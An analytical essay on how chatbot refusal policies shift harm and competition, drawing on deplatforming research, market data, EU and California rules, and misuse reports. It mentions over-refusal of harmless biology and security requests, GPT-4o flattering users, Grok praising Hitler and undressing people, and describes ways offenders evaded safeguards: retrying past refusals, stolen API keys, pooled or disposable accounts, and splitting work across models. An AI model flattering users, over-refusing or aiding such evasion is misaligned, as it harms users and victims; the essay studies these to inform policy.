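Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), it announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers, who it alleged were biased. It also allowed more insults about subjects such as immigration and gender, and limited its automatic filters mainly to severe violations.

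For the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States as in the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. But Meta counts only posts that break its current rules, so insults it now permits don't appear in these figures.

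Advertisers did not leave Meta as they had left X. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to about $201 billion, and its daily users rose from 3.35 billion to 3.58 billion. One reason may be that Meta has millions of advertisers, many of them small businesses that can't easily reach as many customers elsewhere. If so, Meta's size made it safer to loosen its rules, contrary to the assumption behind the claim about large companies. Musk's public quarrels with advertisers also made X a more obvious target.

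### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A ban from Twitter hurts mostly because people can't take their audience with them. Someone who wants a chatbot to write an erotic story or explain how to make a weapon just needs a good enough model, not an audience. Losing reach was the clearest benefit of bans in Ali and colleagues' results, but it would do little to limit these uses. It could still limit propaganda or fake nudes meant to humiliate someone, because their maker has to post them somewhere. A social network can remove such an image whichever model produced it. Grok was unusual because it created the images and published them in the same place.

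A social network is also of little use to someone whose friends have not joined it. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) describes how many academics chose to leave Twitter for Mastodon, but the move lost momentum. Banned communities partly avoided this problem by moving together. Buntain, Innes and colleagues report in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* that after the bans of January 2021, people often announced their new accounts to their old followers. Someone refused by a chatbot usually has nobody to organize a move or recommend a destination, but doesn't have to persuade anyone else to switch, because the new model works just as well if nobody does.

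When restrictions push people to another service, its existing users are safer if the service is a chatbot than if it is a social network. Voat's gaming community became more toxic because its members read what the newcomers wrote, but someone who uses a permissive chatbot for homework doesn't see what people who left ChatGPT ask it.

A refusal is also much narrower than a ban. The user keeps the account and can still use it for everything else, so they have less reason to leave. A change in a model's behavior policy is more like Tumblr's rule against one type of content than like Twitter's suspensions, which resemble the account bans that AI companies impose for repeated or serious misuse.

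The effect on newcomers probably carries over to chatbots. Earlier research cited by Ahmed found that when Reddit hid a forum behind a warning and removed it from searches, recruitment fell substantially but existing members' behavior barely changed. A strict default in a popular chatbot may similarly deter people who try something harmful on impulse, but do little to stop those prepared to look for another model.

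Open-weight models differ from social networks more than other AI models do, because someone who loses access to one can find an identical copy elsewhere. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, the site went offline and its users had to settle for a different site with different people on it. Even a website can survive such pressure, though, if its owners keep backups and find new hosts. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) describes how Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, returned after several technology companies had cut it off in 2022.

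## How different refusal policies affect competition

Gab and Parler attracted people whom Twitter had restricted or banned. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) found a similar effect among AI models, where refusals by the best models help weaker open ones to compete. A rule that made every developer refuse the same requests could therefore make the market more concentrated.

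### What a strict model leaves to its rivals

Kireyev and Vitorino used votes from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, to model how users decide whether to write a safe or a risky prompt and which model's answer they prefer when either model might refuse. They then worked out from the results how moderation policies affect market shares.

Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they refused more than open ones. Someone with a risky prompt may prefer a mediocre answer to a refusal from a better model. The London School of Economics' repository has only the abstract, which gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The study compares proprietary models with open ones, which is different from comparing large companies with small ones, because some large companies, such as Meta and Alibaba, publish open models.

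In a hypothetical market with two suppliers, the stronger one is also stricter. It wins 90% of ordinary requests but only 20% of risky ones, which make up a fifth of all requests, so its overall share is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Here the index is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 0.64. If a law made the weaker supplier refuse just as much, so that risky requests split like ordinary ones, the stronger supplier's share would rise to 90% and the index to 0.82.

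| | Strong supplier's share of risky requests | Its overall share | Concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the strong supplier is strict | 20% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Both are equally strict | 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Both are equally strict, but half of the risky requests move to downloaded models | 45% | 81% | 0.67 |

The third row allows for people who run altered models at home, where the law would be hard to enforce. If they count as part of the market, concentration rises much less.

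The index would also reach 0.82 if the strong supplier relaxed its rules to match its rival's. The weaker supplier's advantage comes from the difference between the two policies, so it loses that advantage if either supplier matches the other. Relaxing its rules would bring the strong supplier another 14% of the market, which counts as "extra profit" in the rule for when to loosen a model.

Kireyev and Vitorino used a discrete choice model, which infers how much people value each option from what they choose. In the simplest version, a supplier that users value v units more than its only rival wins this share:

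share = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The strong supplier wins 90% of ordinary requests with a quality lead of 2.2 units. For it to win only 20% of risky requests, refusals must lower its appeal there by about 3.6 units, which puts it 1.4 units behind. If its quality lead grew to 5 units, it would win about 80% of risky requests despite its refusals. Weaker models therefore win a smaller share of risky requests as the quality gap widens.

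### One supplier or several

The example assumes that people choose a supplier separately for each request. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analyzed LMArena votes under that assumption and under the opposite one, that each user commits to one supplier for all requests.

The effect of refusals on competition depends heavily on whether users can switch freely between companies or must pick one. Suppose an answer from the strong supplier is worth 10 to a user, an answer from its rival is worth 8, and a refusal is worth nothing. A user who can switch freely takes every refused request to the rival. A user who must pick one company stays with the strong supplier unless it refuses more than a fifth of their requests. In that case, a novelist who mostly writes explicit scenes would move all her requests to the rival, including the ordinary ones, while someone who gets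 a refusal once a month would stay.

Real users fall between these extremes. Caoui cites evidence that most firms send the vast majority of their requests to a single model. In Benzell and Fradkin's *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast recorded in May 2025, Fradkin described apps on OpenRouter that used recent models from competing companies side by side, but he said ordinary consumers tend to stay with whatever they already use. On LMArena, switching takes no effort and voters don't know which model produced each answer, so votes there probably overstate how many customers a strict company would lose to a weaker rival.

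Lost customers don't necessarily go to open models either. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, used data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate that when the price of one product rose by 1%, use of another product in the same group (open or proprietary) rose by about 0.126%. Use of a product in the other group rose by only 0.008%. The effect within a group was about 15 times as large as the effect across groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 49.

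If users respond to refusals as they do to price rises, most of the requests that Claude refuses go to another proprietary model. One candidate is Grok, a permissive proprietary model from xAI, which was among the three largest suppliers in Lisk's data. Sorting models into strict proprietary ones and permissive open ones leaves out competition between strict and permissive proprietary models.

But users may not respond to refusals as they do to price rises. Lisk's figures average over all uses, and most requests on OpenRouter carry little risk of refusal. A programmer who finds Claude too expensive has several proprietary alternatives, while someone who wants explicit role-play has few. Open models handle a large share of role-play on OpenRouter, which suggests that people switch between proprietary and open models more readily for that purpose.

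### Whether businesses pay for caution

So far, strictness has only driven customers away from the strong supplier, but it may also attract some. A bank might prefer a customer service model that declines too many requests to one that insults a client. In the invented market, relaxing its rules would raise the strong supplier's share of risky requests to 90%. The supplier would still lose business overall if cautious companies left and its share of ordinary requests fell below 72.5%.

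The best public evidence on what businesses buy comes from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks the AI spending of more than 70,000 US businesses. Sizov (2026) reports in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Anthropic passed OpenAI among these businesses in May 2026. By July, 43.5% of them paid Anthropic, 39.7% paid OpenAI and 4.0% paid xAI, according to Fang (2026) in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*.

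The order fits the idea that businesses prefer caution, since Anthropic markets its safety and xAI markets its permissiveness. It also fits the simpler explanation that businesses thought Claude did their work better. xAI's share had grown by almost a third in a month, so the scandal over Grok's images had not kept all businesses away. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and many large corporations use other payment systems.

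Businesses reacted less warmly to one of Anthropic's own safeguards: the company told Fable 5 users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Many businesses avoid services that store confidential material. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed Fable 5's disappointing uptake to its price and the data retention, and described the retention as a regulatory requirement.

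Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains why the company wants to monitor business customers' traffic. Criminals sometimes steal a customer's login details and use them for attacks, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. Anthropic therefore accepted weaker monitoring for a time, at least partly to satisfy its customers.

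Large customers can negotiate such terms. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) counts 11,900 that spent more than $100,000 with Anthropic. The retention rule probably cost the company some sales, but its effect is hard to separate from other events that summer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards. He mentioned the retention problem along with unpopular versions of Claude Opus and a strong new model from OpenAI.

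None of this shows that businesses will pay more for a model that refuses more. They may instead want control over what the model refuses. If Google published how many developers switch on Gemini's optional filters, that figure would be better evidence of demand for caution than any company's market share.

Some professional customers want fewer refusals. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tested requests from people who defend computer networks. Many of the prompts contained statements such as "I'm on the blue team", which means the defending side. Removing these statements lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the models were more likely to refuse when users claimed to have permission. Biologists have a similar complaint, because Claude Opus 4.7 refused many harmless protein-design prompts.

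Nobody appears to have counted how many security or biology researchers have changed suppliers for this reason, and the logs that Kireyev analyzed don't record where refused users went. Companies can also keep professionals without relaxing the rules for everyone, as Anthropic did by giving Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders. If the strong supplier in the example could verify who was making half of the risky requests, and won 90% of that half, its overall share would rise from 76% to 83%. Vetting costs money and requires trust in the company's judgment, so it may be easier for an established firm than for a startup.

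### Whether rivalry loosens everyone's rules

The data-retention episode is a recent example of competition weakening a safeguard. OpenAI announced new privacy protections for customers around 19 August 2026, and Anthropic offered its exemption less than two weeks later. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, since Anthropic's customers were already complaining.

Competition may have increased since then. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending among Ramp's customers grew by only 1.65% in October. When the market grows this slowly, a supplier can grow quickly only by taking customers from other suppliers.

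Some companies' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the overall risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

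*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, questions whether such clauses leave total risk unchanged. A company may not know enough about a rival's model to judge how dangerous it is. Risk also depends on the number of users. If a small app with 100,000 users allows something harmful and Google then allows it in Gemini, the same behavior reaches a billion people. Two models that each seem acceptable may also do more harm when someone uses them together.

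Anthropic also loosened its published policy in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asked the company to reverse a change in that version of the policy. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei delayed the company's next training run without an industry-wide agreement to slow down.

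The law paper *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that competition between chatbots can by itself substantially reduce harmful content, bias and misinformation. It points out that companies had adopted safeguards voluntarily, before regulators required them.

That argument is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people gives its users a reason to leave. The argument is much weaker when a user asks for a fake nude or help with a cyberattack. The user wants the result and someone else suffers, so a supplier gains users by allowing more.

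Companies' published changes broadly follow this division. OpenAI relaxed its written rules on erotica and Anthropic reduced Claude's refusals of harmless requests, which made their products more attractive. The main moves toward strictness came under other pressure. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors after lawsuits, and xAI restricted Grok's images after governments intervened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, though some of these lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

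Published policies don't show changes that companies make without announcing them, so testing the same prompts before and after a rival's release would provide stronger evidence.

### Legal duties that depend on size

Legislators can counter the pressure to loosen refusal policies, but they have to decide which companies to cover. Safety testing, audits and reports cost roughly the same whatever a company earns. If they cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on them, and one with $20 million spends 25%. Exempting small firms helps them compete, but it also allows them to stay less careful than large ones. A rule for everyone prevents that but makes it harder for small firms to compete.

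| Rule | Whom it covers | Difference in strictness between large and small firms | Effect on small firms' ability to compete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act, extra duties | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Widens it | Helps them |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Depends on who trained the model | Hurts small firms that train very large models |
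| EU AI Act, open-source exemptions | Open models below that level | Little direct effect | Helps open developers of any size |
| California's SB 53, full duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Widens it | Helps them |
| EU ban on AI tools that undress people | Everyone | Narrows it | Closes a market that some small firms served |

None of these laws sets a general refusal rate, so the effects on strictness are mostly indirect.

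The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Once a service reaches 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate it as very large. The company must then assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. If it fails to do so, it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The risks it must assess include those to freedom of expression, so these duties can discourage refusals as well as encourage them.

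Chatbots are hard to classify under this law. It covers Grok as a feature of X, where users see each other's posts, but a private conversation with an assistant is not obviously a platform. Search features are easier to classify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold.

The EU AI Act measures the computing power that went into training the model, not the size of the company. Above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A common approximation for the number of operations is:

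operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took an estimated total of roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A large company can therefore have models on both sides of the threshold, while a startup that trains a very large model takes on the full duties.

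Developers of free, open models below the threshold don't have to give regulators and other businesses the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This exemption helps Meta and Alibaba as well as small developers.

People who alter an open model mostly avoid the Act's duties for model developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that.

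California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue thresholds. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliated companies, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In practice, the revenue threshold exempts few companies, because hardly anyone can afford such a training run without large revenue or a lot of money from investors.

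Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after publicly opposing SB 1047, an earlier and much stronger California bill. Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, since it already published the kind of framework the law requires. The law could create new work for less careful rivals of similar size, but it largely leaves smaller ones alone, so it would be a poor way to shut out startups.

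Several of these rules took effect or changed in 2026. SB 53 came into force in January, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August. New York's RAISE Act, as amended that year, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Amendments to the EU AI Act gave somewhat larger businesses some of the concessions already given to small ones, such as simpler documentation. They also added the ban on tools that digitally undress people.

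That ban is the closest of these rules to the uniform policy that Kireyev and Vitorino modeled, but it may not increase concentration as they describe. In the hypothetical market, the strong supplier gains because people still have risky requests and choose a supplier by quality once the policy is uniform. Someone who wants an app to undress a classmate in a photo has no reason to move to Gemini, which also refuses, so the business that small apps lose doesn't go to the large companies.

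## Where the harm ends up

The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people applies to every company, so refused users have no lawful alternative. When a single company tightens its own rules, refused users can still switch to its competitors' products. The public becomes safer only if few enough of them switch, or if those who switch do less harm afterward.

### A formula for one company's tightening

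Suppose a company starts refusing requests that would have led to an amount of harm B. A share d of that harm moves to another service, where it is r times as large. The change in total harm is

change = −B + (d × r × B) = −B × (1 − d × r)

Total harm falls only if d × r is below 1. The table shows two invented cases.

| Share that moves (d) | Relative size after the move (r) | d × r | Effect of tightening |
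| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Prevents 85% of the blocked harm |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | Adds 20% to it |

In the second case, 40% of the harm disappears, but the other 60% doubles.

The fewer people move, the worse the other service must be to cancel the benefit. After Reddit banned one forum, the usernames of about 7% of its regular posters turned up on Voat. If only that share moved, the harm they cause would have to become 14 times as large to cancel the benefit. If everyone moved, any increase in harm would leave the public worse off.

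People who meant no harm need a second term. Some legitimate users whom the company wrongly refuses also leave, perhaps for an app with poor privacy or no help for people in a crisis. If W is the number of these wrongly refused users, m the share who move and h the average extra harm that follows from each move, then

change = −B × (1 − d × r) + W × m × h

In the first case, if B is 100 units, tightening prevents 85. But if the company also wrongly refuses 10,000 people and a tenth of them leave, those 1,000 people add 50 units at 0.05 units of extra harm each, and tightening prevents only 35 overall. At 0.1 units each, they add 100, and total harm rises by 15. Over-refusal can therefore cancel the benefit even when few offenders move, because a popular assistant has far more legitimate users than offenders.

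Neither term counts the help that people lose when they give up, as when a biologist drops a harmless question.

### What sets r

Nobody has measured d or r for an AI service, but it is fairly clear what r depends on. It is lower if the new model is less capable, and higher if monitoring is weak or nobody can receive a complaint or ban the user, because an offender can then carry on for longer. If the new model is half as useful to an offender, but he can use it for six months when the old service would have banned him after two, r is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

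A permissive app that runs on its own servers is an intermediate case. Its operator can see requests and close accounts, and a victim can at least complain to someone. A downloaded model offers none of this, and its refusal training can be a weak barrier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused test tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the testers got past this by trying again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

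When offenders move to other models, investigators can also lose sight of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. This is one of the few documented cases in which a refused project apparently continued elsewhere, and OpenAI knows about it only because the user kept using ChatGPT to edit reports. The reports also described AI models, mostly Chinese, running on the operation's own computers, where no AI company could monitor their use.

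### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability part of r depends on how good the unguarded alternatives are. The table gives recent estimates of how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
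| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on an index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The two Epoch figures come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The four-month average covers the period since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

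*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that open models lag the frontier by about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks or accidentally train on the questions. Estimates based on public benchmarks may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

In cybersecurity, open models' lag behind closed models seems to have shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. AISI does not assume that open models will match those jumps as quickly.

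Strict closed models delay new and difficult kinds of attack, because open models lag behind them. Defenders with access to the best models get several months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can attempt the same attack with an open model. They need to use that time well. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

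The lag matters much less for tasks that AI has long been able to do well. A model six months behind can still write a convincing scam email or produce a fake nude. For these tasks, r depends almost entirely on monitoring and on whether anyone can intervene.

### Cyber misuse

Many of the hackers the companies have caught go to a lot of trouble to use models with safeguards. If hackers cared mainly about avoiding refusals, they would use altered open models instead.

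Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using Claude only through stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to it. He targeted 42 organizations and got into at least 14. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes and failed.

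Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar behavior. A group linked to China used software that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, so that losing one to a ban hardly matters. Even some products sold to criminals as unrestricted AI depend on mainstream models. According to Hultquist (2026) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, relied on commercial ones.

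Stolen access is attractive for reasons besides the model's quality. Anthropic points out that a thief can resell a key, run attacks at the victim's expense and hide behind the victim's name. A paying customer would not choose Claude for its price. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but an attacker with a stolen key pays nothing. The hunt for an unreleased Claude model is better evidence that some offenders want the most capable system, because there were easier ways to get free computing.

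But attackers don't always use the strongest model. Anthropic's cyber cases all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter cyber safeguards. Those safeguards may have worked, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the period ended, and only selected customers could use Mythos. Some attackers may also have settled for an older Claude model because it did what they wanted. If so, Anthropic's strictness on its best model moved them to another of its own products, where it could still catch them.

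Offenders also combine models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the groups OpenAI banned increasingly appeared to use several. An attacker can give the hardest work to Claude and the requests Claude refuses to an open model, so a refusal may move only one step of an operation to another model. Free software for coordinating many AI agents makes this easier. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk offenders now stand out by how they orchestrate AI rather than by technical skill.

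All this evidence is biased in the same way, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly see people who use their own products. A group that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines will not appear in their account data. In May 2026 Google described a criminal group's attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped, but it did not think the model was Gemini and named no other. The threat reports show that many offenders want leading models, but not what share of all offenders do.

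Security firms could gather better evidence on d. Anthropic published internet addresses and domains that several of the banned groups used, and the firms could check whether attacks from them slowed, stopped or continued at the same pace after the bans. Groups change addresses, so fewer attacks from the published ones would not prove that the groups had given up, but attacks that continued at the same pace would suggest that losing Claude had made little difference.

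From these cases, I think r is probably below 1 for difficult attacks, at least for several months after a new model appears, and close to or above 1 for routine ones.

### Sexual images of real people and children

Image generators have been good enough for abusers' purposes for years. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, studied one dark web forum for its 2023 report *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*. Users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

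The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category. Earlier in 2025, it had reported that offenders appeared to be retraining freely available video models on footage of real abuse. These figures include only the videos analysts found, and one person can make hundreds, but the increase is too large to be explained by more thorough searching alone.

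For committed offenders like these, a refusal from Gemini or ChatGPT probably prevents little. Most can switch to an altered model run at home, and r is at least 1 because that model is good enough for their purposes and nobody monitors it.

Many people who act on impulse would never install an image generator, but they will press a button in an app they already have. When Grok's public account began undressing people on request, its output rose about 14-fold within days, which suggests that the easy tool created much of the demand. If so, d is low for this group, and a mainstream company that refuses can prevent a lot of harm. Those who do move will probably go to dedicated "nudify" websites. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in July 2025 that 85 such sites had together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. An image from one of these sites may do less damage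 than one that Grok posted publicly under the victim's own photograph, but it may do as much if the user spreads it through a school.

People can also take images made with mainstream tools and use them in tools that produce worse material. In January 2026 the IWF told the BBC that it had found sexualized images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok. One user had then used another company's tool to produce material in the most severe category. If Grok had refused, that user might have started with the other tool, so this case doesn't show what a refusal would have prevented.

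### Companionship and self-harm

With companion chatbots, the person at risk is usually the user, and a refusal can do harm. If someone mentions suicide and the chatbot responds with a curt message that it can't discuss the subject, they may close the app or look for one that will.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) compared general assistants with companion chatbots. They tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in trouble, including one with suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time and companion chatbots about 22%. The assistants referred the supposed teenager to a source of help in about 73% of conversations, while the companions did so in about 11%.

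A teenager who leaves ChatGPT for a companion app is therefore likely to get worse help in a crisis. However, the study compared types of product rather than sizes of company, and Meta's rules for its own chatbots show that a very large company can also run companion chatbots carelessly. The tests were also short, while the worst known cases developed over months.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If clumsy refusals drove 1% of them, or 12,000 people, to companion apps, and Brewster's rates applied, about 7,300 more people a week would get a poor response. But if ChatGPT failed 17% of the time, it would give a poor response to about 204,000 of the 1.2 million. The rates come from simulated teenagers and may not hold for real users of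 any one product. The comparison still suggests that how well the largest assistants handle these conversations matters more than how many people their refusals drive away.

Small apps can do more harm per user, as Character.AI's history suggests, because people come to them for attachment and stay for hours. This makes the second term of the formula especially important. Most people who want a companion have done nothing wrong, and a large company that simply turns them away has no influence over what they find next.

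### What embarrasses a company and what hurts people

Companies tend to correct a fault quickly when anyone can see it in a screenshot. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so much that they posted examples of it praising absurd ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. When Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, xAI started deleting the posts the same day.

Harm in private conversations can last much longer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The weakness OpenAI acknowledged appears over a long conversation rather than in any single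 answer, so no screenshot could have revealed it.

The invented figures in this table show why a company that looks only at its own losses would set its priorities this way.

| | Racist joke | Dangerous medical advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to people | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Chance that the public blames the company | 10% | 0.01% |
| Cost to the company if it does | $10 million | $50 million |
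| Company's expected cost | $1 million | $5,000 |

The advice does 1,000 times as much harm, but the company expects to lose 200 times as much from the joke.

Displaced harm is even easier to overlook, because people rarely connect it to the company that refused the request. A company that cares only about its reputation will count all the blocked harm as a success, whatever the values of d and r.

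Some of what companies do doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI heavily restrict biology requests, although no public disaster has forced them to, and both publish accounts of misuse that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. Those reports also make the companies look vigilant, but a company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have little reason to disclose that criminals had used its model to rob airlines and government agencies.

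### Marginal risk and its limits

Defenders of permissive releases often ask what a model adds to the danger that already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this question into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. To show that open models increase a risk, they argue, an analyst should:

1. Specify who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
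2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, for instance from web searches, ordinary software and closed models.
3. Account for existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Show how much open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found that most research at the time had skipped some of these steps and did not establish the marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model can write a phishing email, but not whether a lack of such emails had been limiting scammers. In their worked examples, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

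The IWF's findings support the second judgment, but the first now looks much weaker. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a Chinese-speaking group whose automated work with Claude identified more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Claude is a closed model, but open models now trail closed ones by only a few months. The method can account for this change because anyone can repeat its six steps with new evidence, but a reassuring result from 2024 can't be assumed to hold for a model released in 2026.

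A more basic objection, which also applied to OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, is that small increases in risk add up. If each new open model raises a risk by 5%, then after 24 releases the risk is 1.05²⁴, or about 3.2, times what it was at the start. Measuring each release against the risk at a fixed date would show the total increase, but it can lead regulators to block the 24th release when most of the danger came from the first 23 and would remain. Defenses also improve in the meantime, so a more capable model doesn't always mean a higher risk.

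Closed models raise the same problem. Suppose ten equally capable services all fulfil a harmful request. If one of them starts refusing, its users switch to the other nine, d and r are both 1, and total harm stays the same. Each company would therefore be right to say that refusing alone would not reduce harm. If all ten refuse, the harm stops, except from people who can use a downloaded model instead. How much harm a company prevents by refusing thus depends on whether the others already refuse, and the last to refuse prevents all the harm that the ten services still made possible.
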